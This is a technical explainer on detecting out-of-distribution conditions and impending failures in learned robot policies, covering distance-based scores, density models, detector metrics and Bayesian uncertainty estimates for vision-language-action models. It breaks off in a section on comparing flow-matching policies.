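# Out-of-distribution detection in robot learning, with Bayesian measures of novel tasks and environments

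## What out-of-distribution means for a robot that learns

Out-of-distribution detection in robot learning means recognising when a robot has met conditions that its training data did not cover. A robot that learns from data acts through a policy, a learned function that maps its observations and any instruction to actions. The policy returns an action even for unfamiliar observations. A detector runs alongside the policy and computes a score that should rise when the robot leaves familiar conditions. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the robot switches to a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

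In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm in simulation to lift mugs, using 500 mugs of varied proportions. An overhead camera supplied a depth map of the object, and the policy chose a position and angle for a single grasp. An attempt succeeded if the arm raised the mug by 10 centimetres without the palm of the gripper touching it. From the training results, the researchers derived an upper bound of 10%, with 99% confidence, on the policy's expected failure rate for mugs and positions from the same distribution. Their detector raised no alarm for mugs from that distribution. When the arm was given bowls, it failed often enough that the detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three with a real arm.

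Bowls are out-of-distribution (OOD) for this policy because they come from a different distribution than the training data. The term also applies to cases that the training data cover poorly. An observation, a task or an environment can be OOD even when the other two are not. For example, a robot trained extensively in one kitchen may be given a task that nobody demonstrated there. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of OOD, and many leave theirs implicit. Farid and colleagues use a narrow definition, under which test environments are OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than on the training distribution. A change in lighting that does not affect performance therefore does not count.

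### Policies that learn from demonstrations

The mug policy learned from successes and failures in simulation, but many newer policies learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, an expert performs a task and a network learns to reproduce the expert's action at each observation.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built one from a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text on the internet, and trained it further on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once, which in π0 contains 50 actions. Robots usually carry out only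 the beginning of a chunk before the policy receives a new observation, but this can take half a second to a second, according to Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. A score that depends on the policy's output can change only when the policy receives a new observation.

Many of these policies produce a chunk by refining random numbers. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) applied the idea to robot control. A network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted action sequence, and at run time the policy removes noise from a random sequence, step by step, until a usable one remains. Good results typically take nearly 100 steps, according to *STEP* (2026). Flow matching, which π0 uses, is a variant that needs fewer. During training the network receives mixtures of a demonstrated chunk and noise, and learns a velocity, the direction that leads from the noise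 towards the demonstrated chunk. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeats the update

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where *o* is the observation, *v* is the learned velocity and τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). With δ = 0.1 this takes ten steps.

Because the starting noise differs each time, the same observation can lead to different action chunks. If some demonstrators went around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy can produce either path. A wide spread among sampled actions therefore does not prove that the policy lacks training for the situation.

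### How conditions shift

Sinha and colleagues describe changes in conditions using the notation of supervised learning, where *x* is a model's input and *y* is the correct output. In imitation learning, *x* is the observation and *y* is the expert's action. The training data follow a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), and different parts of this distribution can change.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same. For example, a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images may fly at night, when trees look different but should still be recognized as trees. The move from mugs to bowls is closest to this kind of shift, because the depth maps are new but the right grasp for any given depth map has not changed.

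In label shift, the outputs change in frequency, but each output still corresponds to the same kind of input. For example, a robot with a pedestrian detector might move to a country where there are more pedestrians but they look much the same.

In concept shift, the relation between input and output changes. For example, as a drone's actuators wear out, the same command produces a different movement, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes dangerously inaccurate.

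These differences limit what a detector can find. Methods that score how unusual an input is generally apply only to covariate shift, as Sinha and colleagues note. The same is true of approximate Bayesian methods. A worn motor may not change the first camera image of a flight, and a single street scene can't show that pedestrians have become more common. To find either change, a detector needs data on outcomes or many observations taken together.

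### Shifts that the robot causes

A robot can also leave familiar conditions through its own actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The demonstrator grasped well, so the training data may not include a cup hanging crookedly from the gripper. The policy then has to act on an OOD observation and is more likely to err again, which researchers call compounding error.

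Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on the observations an expert would meet. If errors did not affect later observations, the policy would make *T*ε errors on average in a task of *T* steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the expected number can instead reach *T*²ε, because after one mistake the robot may see nothing that resembles the demonstrations. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the worst case is 100 expected mistakes instead of one. Their method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it visits, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. In favourable problems, the expected number of errors then grows roughly linearly with *T*.

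That analysis suits discrete choices. The worst case is harsher for continuous actions such as motor commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps small disturbances. This result does not always apply to chunked and diffusion policies. In the paper's simulation of one such hard system, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further.

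In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, robots did better when they executed long stretches of an action chunk mainly because human demonstrators act partly on memory. A policy that receives only the last frame or two cannot reproduce such behaviour one action at a time. Policies given a long enough history performed best when they took a new observation after every action. Compounding error, the usual explanation for the benefit of long stretches, also mattered, but less.

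Because each observation depends on earlier actions, a robot's data also violate the basic statistical assumption that samples are independent draws from one distribution. Conditions that persist violate it too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle whose perception model trains on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, although the vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on any one trip. A thousand frames from a foggy drive give hardly more information about the range of weather than one frame does. A detector that treated them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident, whether or not it raised an alarm.

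### A change in the world or a limit of the model

Sinha and colleagues describe two ways to think about OOD data. The first is distributional shift, a difference between the population of situations in training and the population after deployment. This view suits questions about averages, such as how much accuracy a vision model will lose in a new city. The second, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns which individual predictions of a particular trained model can be trusted.

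The two views can lead to different conclusions. A model may fail on a rare input if its finite training set held few examples of it, even when nothing in the world has changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) likewise stresses that it is hard to tell whether a modern policy is inside its training distribution, and whether it has enough training experience near the current input to behave reliably. Conversely, a real change in the distribution may leave the model as competent as before.

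Functional uncertainty also depends on what the robot uses the model for. A drone can probably keep flying safely if its vision model misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away, but it may crash if the model misses a nearby tree. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue for a system-level view, which traces how a model's errors affect planning, control and the behaviour of the whole robot. They apply this view at different timescales. From moment to moment, a monitor has to catch a dangerous error early enough for a fallback to work. Over an episode, the robot has to cope with conditions that persist, and it can sometimes avoid a shift altogether, for example by not flying aggressively where it has little data. Over months, engineers have to decide which recordings to keep for retraining. The paper is a research agenda and tests no detector, but it explains why a detector's accuracy in flagging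 unfamiliar photographs is weak evidence that it will protect a robot.

### Unfamiliar, unsure or about to fail

An alarm can mean that an input is unfamiliar, that the policy is uncertain, or that the task is going to fail. The three often coincide, but each can occur alone. A mug in a new colour is unfamiliar in colour images but no harder to lift. A policy can be uncertain about which of two routes to take when both work. A robot can also put a familiar object in the wrong place when its policy has low uncertainty.

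A robot can be unsure because it lacks relevant data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the data is random or ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). More relevant data would reduce the first kind but would not remove the second. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to robots. Epistemic uncertainty is about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty can arise when two people demonstrate the same task differently and both are right, or when the gripper touches an object in the same way twice but moves it differently by chance.

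Bayesian statistics gives the distinction a precise form. Many functions *f* could fit the same demonstrations *D*. A prior, *p*(*f*), assigns each function a plausibility before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the plausibility after the data:

$$p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\, p(f)$$

After a robot has trained on 500 mugs, the functions that remain plausible predict similar actions for mugs but may predict very different actions for bowls. This difference between functions is epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of actions that any one of those functions would still predict.

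In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A vague instruction may leave open what the person wants, which no amount of robot data would settle, or it may be wording that was rare in the policy's training data. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) tested vague instructions on ten simulated tasks, keeping the robot's first camera images and its own position readings fixed and changing only the wording. The researchers expected vaguer wording to lower success and raise uncertainty. With the policy's standard output head, the uncertainty estimates stayed almost flat. With an augmented head, which used features that the pre-trained policy already computed, all but one of the estimators gave higher uncertainty. A low uncertainty score can therefore result from a poor estimator rather than a safe situation.

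A detector gets some of its evidence for an alarm before the robot moves and the rest while the robot acts. At first it has only the scene and the instruction or, in meta-imitation learning, a cue, which is a demonstration that shows the robot which task to do. Meta-imitation learning trains a robot on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from one or a few demonstrations. The detector can check whether these inputs are familiar or ambiguous, and an alarm at this point causes little disruption because the robot hasn't moved yet. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) runs such a check on the first image and instruction, and uses a separate model that follows the robot's actions to predict failure.

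A detector that runs during a task can use the history of the attempt so far. Agia defines failure detection as deciding at each step, from the history of states and actions, whether the attempt will fail if the policy continues. He argues that scores for individual inputs do not fully capture failures that build up from several related errors, and that they can flag attempts that go on to succeed. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined a score for unfamiliar states with a score for the consistency of successive actions, and found that the two caught different failures.

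After several trials, a detector can compare actual outcomes with expected ones, as Farid and colleagues did with the bowls. This is the most direct evidence about performance, and it could reveal the worn motor that a camera check would miss. But the robot must first fail a few times, which matters far more for a drone above a street than for a robot working with bowls on a table.

### Measuring a detector's errors

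Zhu and colleagues tested their first-image check on ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to do household manipulation tasks. They collected 500 ordinary starts and 1,400 starts in which they had changed the background, camera, wording, light, image noise, object layout or initial state of the robot. The check flagged 84.57% of the changed starts (the recall, or true positive rate) and 6.20% of the ordinary starts (the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate).

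Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here the percentages correspond to about 1,184 correct alarms and 31 false ones, a precision of 97%. Precision depends heavily on how common OOD starts are. If only one start in a hundred were OOD, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 12%.

All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it would catch more OOD cases but raise more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The first-image check reached an AUROC of 0.9454. A high AUROC means that some threshold could work well, but it doesn't identify which one.

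All of these measures also depend on what counts as a correct alarm. Of Zhu and colleagues' 1,400 runs with changed starts, 751 succeeded, so a detector that flagged exactly those 1,400 runs would have a precision of only 46% if it were judged as a predictor of failure.

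## Measuring how far an observation lies from the training data

One way to detect an unfamiliar observation, without needing examples of failure, is to measure how far it lies from the training data. An engineer first passes the demonstrations through a frozen encoder, a neural network whose weights no longer change, which turns each observation into a list of numbers called features. The encoder may be a general-purpose image network or part of the policy itself. The engineer then summarises the features, for example by their mean and spread. When the robot runs, the same encoder converts each new observation into features, and a score measures how poorly they fit the summary.

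The reference data should come from the same points in a task at which the detector will run. To check an observation before the robot moves, Keller and colleagues used only the first observation of each demonstration, about 1,500 in all. To score observations during a task, they used every tenth frame of the demonstrations, about 10,000 in all.

Comparing raw camera images is a poor way to measure novelty because the number of pixels that change doesn't reliably show how much the task has changed. A small bump to the camera changes pixels all over the image, although the task is the same. If someone removes the mug the robot should lift, the task becomes impossible, although only a small patch of the image changes. Features from the policy's encoder are more relevant because the policy computes its actions from them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime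 for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that anomalies in these features indicate failure better than anomalies in raw observations.

### Distances to neighbours and clusters

Let φ(*o*) be the features of an observation *o*. A nearest-neighbour score compares them with the features of the *k* most similar training observations, *N*ₖ(*o*):

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(o)} \left(1 - \cos(\phi(o), \phi(o_i))\right)$$

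Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so the score is zero when they point in the same direction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses this score as a baseline for detecting VLA failures. The score depends only on nearby examples, so it works when the training data form several separate groups, such as different tasks. However, the detector has to store the features of every training observation and search through them.

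Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a more compact method called PCA-kmeans. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the features to the directions in which they vary most. The k-means algorithm then divides the training observations into 64 clusters, and the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre:

$$s(o) = \min_{j} \lVert P\phi(o) - c_j \rVert$$

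where *P* is the reduction and *c*ⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*. The detector stores only 64 centres, however many demonstrations there are.

An engineer who has recordings of failures can also use them. The distance baselines in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* give a high score to an observation that is far from successful attempts and close to failed ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance gives a change of 0.5 the same weight in every feature, although some features vary widely in training and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It uses the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

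$$d^2(o) = (\phi(o)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(o)-\mu)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new observation lies 0.5 from the mean on each. The first feature contributes (0.5/1)² = 0.25 to the squared distance, and the second contributes (0.5/0.1)² = 25 because its value is five standard deviations from the mean.

The covariance matrix also makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance is about 0.26 if both are 0.5 above their means, but 5 if one is 0.5 above and the other is 0.5 below.

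With many features and few observations, the training data hardly vary in some directions. Dividing by a variance close to zero then turns small differences into large distances. Engineers can prevent this by adding a small constant to the variances. Keller and colleagues instead blend the covariance matrix with a simpler one in which all features vary equally and independently.

A single mean and covariance matrix describe the training data as one cloud. If the data form two clouds, the mean may fall in the empty space between them, and an observation there would get a very low distance score even though it resembles nothing in training.

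### Last-layer distance for vision-language-action models

Seligmann and colleagues adapted the Mahalanobis distance to VLAs. Their last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD) is the part of their VLA-FAIL detector that scores how unfamiliar a state is. It uses the feature vectors, or tokens, that the policy's final layer turns into actions, with one token for each action in the chunk.

In a flow-matching policy, these features depend on the random starting noise as well as the observation, so the same camera image could get a different score each time. LLMD avoids this by drawing one noise sample and reusing it for every observation, both in the training data and on the robot. It takes the features at the first flow step, where pure noise is a normal input for any observation. At a later step, the input would be a partly finished action, and a fixed one might be normal for some observations but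 not for others.

The score is

$$s(o) = \max_{1 \le j \le H}\; (f_j(o)-\mu_j)^\top (\Sigma_j + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_j(o)-\mu_j)$$

where *f*ⱼ(*o*) is the token for the *j*-th of *H* actions, μⱼ and Σⱼ are the mean and covariance of that token over the training data, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Because LLMD takes the maximum, one unusual token is enough to raise the score.

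Seligmann and colleagues tested whether each token needs its own statistics. They measured penalised detection time, the fraction of an episode that passes before an alarm, with a missed failure counted as 1. They combined the results for different thresholds into one number, which is lower when alarms are earlier and more precise. On a real-robot drawer task, pooling the statistics of all tokens worsened the result from 0.19 to 0.24 for X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters. On a kitchen task, it worsened from 0.20 to 0.42. They suggest that actions further in the future are harder to predict and require different features.

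### Reconstruction error and random network distillation

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then restores the input from that code. After training on familiar data, it should restore familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

where *E* compresses the input *x* and *D* restores it. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) lists this among the established approaches in robotics. One weakness is that an autoencoder may also restore inputs it has never met. If it has learned to copy edges and shading in general, it may reproduce a bowl accurately after training only on mugs. For precise insertion tasks, the same paper uses a simpler signal, the difference between the contact force that the policy predicted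 and the force that the robot measured.

Random network distillation (RND) uses an arbitrary target instead of the input itself. A target network *g* has random weights that never change. A second network, *f*, learns to reproduce the target's output on familiar observations, and the score is the remaining error:

$$s(o) = \lVert f(\phi(o)) - g(\phi(o)) \rVert$$

Training does not force the two networks to agree on anything else, so the error tends to grow on unfamiliar observations.

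Römer and colleagues applied RND to the policy's frozen features. They made the learning network slightly larger than the target so that it could match the target closely on familiar data. They trained it on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one, so the method doesn't need the policy's original training data. They summed the score over a window of recent observations because policies can often cope with a brief anomaly.

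### Learned densities

A density model estimates how likely each observation is under the training distribution. The score is then the negative logarithm of that density. A normalising flow is a density model built from an invertible network *f*, which maps the data *x* to simple Gaussian noise. The density of *x* is

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

where *p*_Z is the density of the noise and the determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. If the training data followed a single Gaussian distribution, the score would equal half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A flow can also fit more complicated shapes.

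*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalising flow to monitor how objects move. A segmentation model outlines the relevant objects in each camera frame, and the detector samples points within the outlines. The flow, trained only on successful demonstrations, estimates how likely the recent positions of these points are, given the task and the recent positions of the arm and gripper. For example, a block that lies still is normal before a grasp but abnormal if the arm is already moving away to deliver it.

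The researchers tested RC-NF on simulated LIBERO tasks with three kinds of fault: the gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped from the gripper, or the arm moved towards the wrong compartment. RC-NF reached an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the detector of Xu and colleagues, which uses image features. GPT-5, a general model from 2025 that assessed the scene once a second, reached 0.85 overall but only 0.49 when the arm went to the wrong compartment. Without information about the robot's own position, RC-NF's average fell to 0.72.

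In simulation, Zhou and colleagues used computer graphics to make the sampled points reproducible, so the simulation results may not reflect errors in outlining real objects. On a real arm controlled by π0, RC-NF raised an alarm when a drawer closed as the robot was about to put a ball in it. RC-NF could detect such anomalies within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

Xu and colleagues built their density score, logpZO, with flow matching. An exact density would require an integral along the whole path from observation to noise, which is hard to estimate with many features. Their score avoids this integral. The network learns a velocity *v* that leads from the features *x* of a familiar observation to Gaussian noise, the opposite direction to a policy that turns noise into actions. For a new observation, the detector takes a single step and measures where it lands:

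$$z = x + v(x, 0), \qquad s(x) = \lVert z \rVert^2$$

Xu and colleagues reason that familiar observations land close to ordinary Gaussian noise, while anomalous ones land further out.

However, the single step does not give an exact likelihood. Standard flow matching pairs each training observation *x* with a random noise sample, and the network cannot infer the sample from *x*. The prediction with the smallest average error is therefore −*x*, which moves the observation to zero, the mean of the noise. A perfectly trained network would give *z* = 0 for every familiar observation. The score is high where the network's output is far from this result, so in practice logpZO may work much like RND, but with a known target instead of a random one.

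### How the scores compare

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in their detector, FAIL-Detect. In simulation, robots placed a square nut on a rod, moved a can, passed a hammer from one arm to another, or assembled a frame. They ran each task both normally and with a camera raised by 10 centimetres partway through. They calibrated the thresholds on successful runs, in most cases with a conformal band that varies over time. They used two measures of accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The other measure weights these two shares by the policy's success rate. The four tasks, two conditions and two measures gave 16 comparisons.

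LogpZO was among the best three scores in 11 of the 16 comparisons, RND in 10 and PCA-kmeans in 3. Even with the best score chosen for each case, balanced accuracy averaged only about 76%, compared with 50% for chance.

The researchers also tested a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. In some runs they disturbed the towel or changed the starting scene, for example by using a towel of a new colour. LogpZO ranked in the top three scores in 9 of 12 comparisons, RND in 8 and PCA-kmeans in 7. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 74%. These tests used at most 50 runs per condition, compared with up to 2,000 in simulation, so they are weaker evidence about which score is best.

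Römer and colleagues compared the same three types of score on three simulated and two real tasks. Average balanced accuracy was 69% for logpZO, 67% for their version of RND and 61% for PCA-kmeans. RND raised its correct alarms after 18% of the maximum episode length on average, and logpZO after 35%. PCA-kmeans raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

These comparisons mix the effects of the formula and the features. Seligmann and colleagues separated the two by applying RND, logpZO and the Mahalanobis distance to the same last-layer features on six real-robot tasks. The average penalised detection times were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.20 respectively for X-VLA, and 0.35, 0.33 and 0.33 for π0.5, a successor to π0. But RND's result for π0.5 worsened from 0.35 to 0.51 when it used features from all flow steps with random starting noise. They mostly ran the two alternatives to their own score only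 once, so small differences between the formulas mean little. For these VLAs, stable features seem to matter more than the choice of formula.

### How distance scores go wrong

In feature collapse, an encoder maps an unfamiliar observation to almost the same features as a familiar one, and no score computed from those features can recover the lost difference. Combining many features into one score can also hide differences. Keller and colleagues computed a Gaussian-process variance from 2,880 averaged image and instruction features and eight numbers that describe the robot's state. When they added a 3-centimetre error to the reported gripper position, this score had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while a score computed from the eight numbers alone reached 1.00.

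Scoring each input separately misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs. In one experiment, a robot received an instruction from another training task whose objects were not in the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, so separate scores for the cameras, instruction and robot state did no better than chance at detecting the mismatch. A score based on features close to the policy's action output, where the network has combined all the inputs, reached an AUROC of 1.00.

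A score may also respond to changes that don't affect the robot's success. In Keller and colleagues' tests, mild noise in the camera images raised the wrist-camera score (AUROC 0.82), but they observed no loss of success. Across all the changes they tried, those that were easier to detect tended to lower success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But some changes that one score detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40.

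Density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, along with transformations that are not specific to the training images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) shows that simpler images tend to receive higher likelihoods. A robot's density model could therefore assign a very high likelihood to an image of a blank wall.

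Another explanation is that a distribution's most likely point may be nothing like a typical sample. In a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at zero. Yet almost all samples lie about √1000 ≈ 32 from zero, because there is far more volume at that distance. An input at exactly zero would get the best possible density score without resembling any training example. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) therefore proposes testing whether a likelihood is typical of the training data, which also catches likelihoods that are too high.

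Density models detect out-of-distribution images better when they are fitted to a network's features than to pixels. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a flow to the features of an existing network and reports state-of-the-art detection results in image classification. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) finds that likelihood works well when the encoder groups images by meaning and the density estimate is accurate.

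*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible score when OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space. A robot's OOD observations are unlikely to be spread this way, since many of them, such as a cup hanging crookedly from the gripper, differ only slightly from familiar scenes.

All these methods also need suitable reference data. LLMD requires the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy, which may not be available to someone who downloads a finished model. Successful runs can replace them, as in the RND detector of Römer and colleagues, but a few dozen runs may not include every situation that the policy can handle. Retraining the policy changes its features, so the detector then needs a new summary of the reference data.

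### Choosing a score for the available data and computing time

The Mahalanobis distance is a good first choice for an engineer who has the training data but little time. On one real-robot task, Seligmann and colleagues needed 70 minutes to prepare it for a VLA, and nearly all of that time was spent computing features. RND took 153 minutes and logpZO took 183, because each requires training another network. The whole VLA-FAIL detector, including LLMD, added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each action prediction at run time.

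Nearest-neighbour distance suits a small collection of demonstrations that covers several distinct tasks. It needs no training, but it takes more memory and search time as the collection grows. PCA-kmeans avoids this problem, but it raised many false alarms in the tests by Römer and colleagues, so it is hard to recommend on its own.

RND is more practical when only successful runs are available. Neither method was consistently better, so logpZO is worth the extra training if an engineer can compare both on the robot's own tasks. LogpZO is also fast enough to run during a task. Xu and colleagues measured 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per score on a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 action chunks.

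RC-NF requires the most equipment and preparation. It needs a segmentation model that runs continuously and a box around each relevant object in the first frame. In the real-robot tests, a separate vision-language model supplied these boxes. RC-NF makes most sense when the likely failures, such as dropped or misplaced items, are visible in how objects move.

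## Estimating a policy's own uncertainty with Bayesian methods

Unlike distance scores, Bayesian methods use the actions in the demonstrations. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among the policies that fit those actions about equally well.

Plausible policies should disagree more where data are sparse. A demonstration makes a policy implausible if that policy would have acted very differently at the same observation. Most priors favour smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the demonstration also constrains actions at similar observations. It barely constrains actions at very different observations, so the plausible policies disagree there almost as much as they did before training.

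This growth depends on the prior. Under a prior that allows only straight lines, two exact data points determine the whole function, so the uncertainty is zero even for inputs far from both. A method can follow Bayes' rule and still be overconfident if its prior excludes the true function.

### Disagreement and randomness

The weights θ of a neural network determine the policy, so a posterior over weights, *p*(θ | *D*), is also a posterior over policies. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard formula to split the variance of the action *a* at an observation *o*:

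$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o, \theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid o, \theta]\right)$$

The first term is the average spread of actions within each policy, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread of the policies' mean actions, and it measures epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). If every plausible policy picks each side with equal probability, each policy's actions have variance 1 and all the means are 0, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If half of the policies always go left and half always go right, each policy's actions have variance 0 but the means have variance 1, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The total variance is 1 in both cases. Sampling actions from a single policy would give a variance of 1 in the first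 case, where data are plentiful, and 0 in the second, where data are missing.

The formula compares only mean actions, which can hide a disagreement. Suppose half of the policies pick a side at random and the other half drive straight at the obstacle (0). All the means are 0, so the epistemic term is 0 as well. A more general measure uses entropy, which describes how spread out a whole distribution is:

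$$I = H\left[p(a \mid o, D)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H[p(a \mid o, \theta)]\right]$$

Here *p*(*a* | *o*, *D*) pools the actions of all plausible policies. In the example, the pooled actions are left, right and straight with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The policies' own entropies average 0.5 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit.

### Approximations and their costs

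Computing the posterior exactly requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. Practical methods instead compare a few plausible networks or place the prior on something simpler than the full set of weights.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the robot runs, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different action. The spread of these actions is used as the measure of uncertainty. The method needs only one set of weights, but each estimate takes several passes. Lee and Har point out that its use is limited for pre-trained VLAs that were not trained with dropout.

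An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. The compute and memory needed to train, store and run an ensemble grow in proportion to the number of networks. Pre-training several vision-language-action models would take too much compute, so Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained policy on the same demonstrations in different random orders.

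The Laplace approximation keeps a single trained network with weights θ̂ and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution around them:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1})$$

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ̂. If a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse, the data determine that weight closely and the Gaussian is narrow in that direction. For SmolVLA, a VLA with 550 million weights, the full matrix would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries. Römer and colleagues therefore applied the approximation only to the last layer and ignored correlations between its weights. Fitting it still took about five hours on one graphics card, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second ensemble member. The second member also gave a much better prediction of which tasks would succeed.

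A Gaussian process places the prior directly on functions instead of on weights. Its uncertainty has an exact formula, but computing time grows with the cube of the number of training observations and memory use grows with the square.

### Confident errors on new inputs

These approximations can give low uncertainty where it should be high. In their review of earlier work, Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions. Methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight can underestimate the uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training data. The spread of predictions can also reflect noise in the data more than a lack of data. The Laplace approximation is also limited to networks close to the trained one.

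Copies of a single pre-trained VLA also share everything the network learned in pre-training. If feature collapse hides the difference between a bowl and a mug, the copies may all reach for a handle that the bowl doesn't have, and their agreement would look like confidence. Underestimating uncertainty matters less when an engineer is choosing which of several tasks needs more demonstrations, because that only requires ranking the tasks correctly, and the ranking can be correct even if all the uncertainties are too small.

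The problem is older than VLAs. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), McAllister, Kahn and colleagues studied robots that predict from camera images whether an action will cause a collision. They observed that approximate Bayesian networks can struggle with OOD images, and that a density model alone would also flag unfamiliar but harmless images. Their method combines the two. A generative model maps the unfamiliar image to a range of familiar images that might correspond to it, and the collision network makes a prediction for each.

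If the unfamiliar part of the image matters for collisions, the familiar versions lead to different predictions and the uncertainty rises; otherwise, the predictions agree. On simulated and real data, this extra step improved all four uncertainty methods the researchers tried. Robots could avoid more impending crashes while spending the same amount of time under their own control.

### Disagreement between two flow-matching policies

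Two flow-matching policies that have learned the same distribution of action chunks may still produce different chunks, because each starts from random noise. If we compared the finished chunks, we would mistake this random variation for disagreement between the policies.

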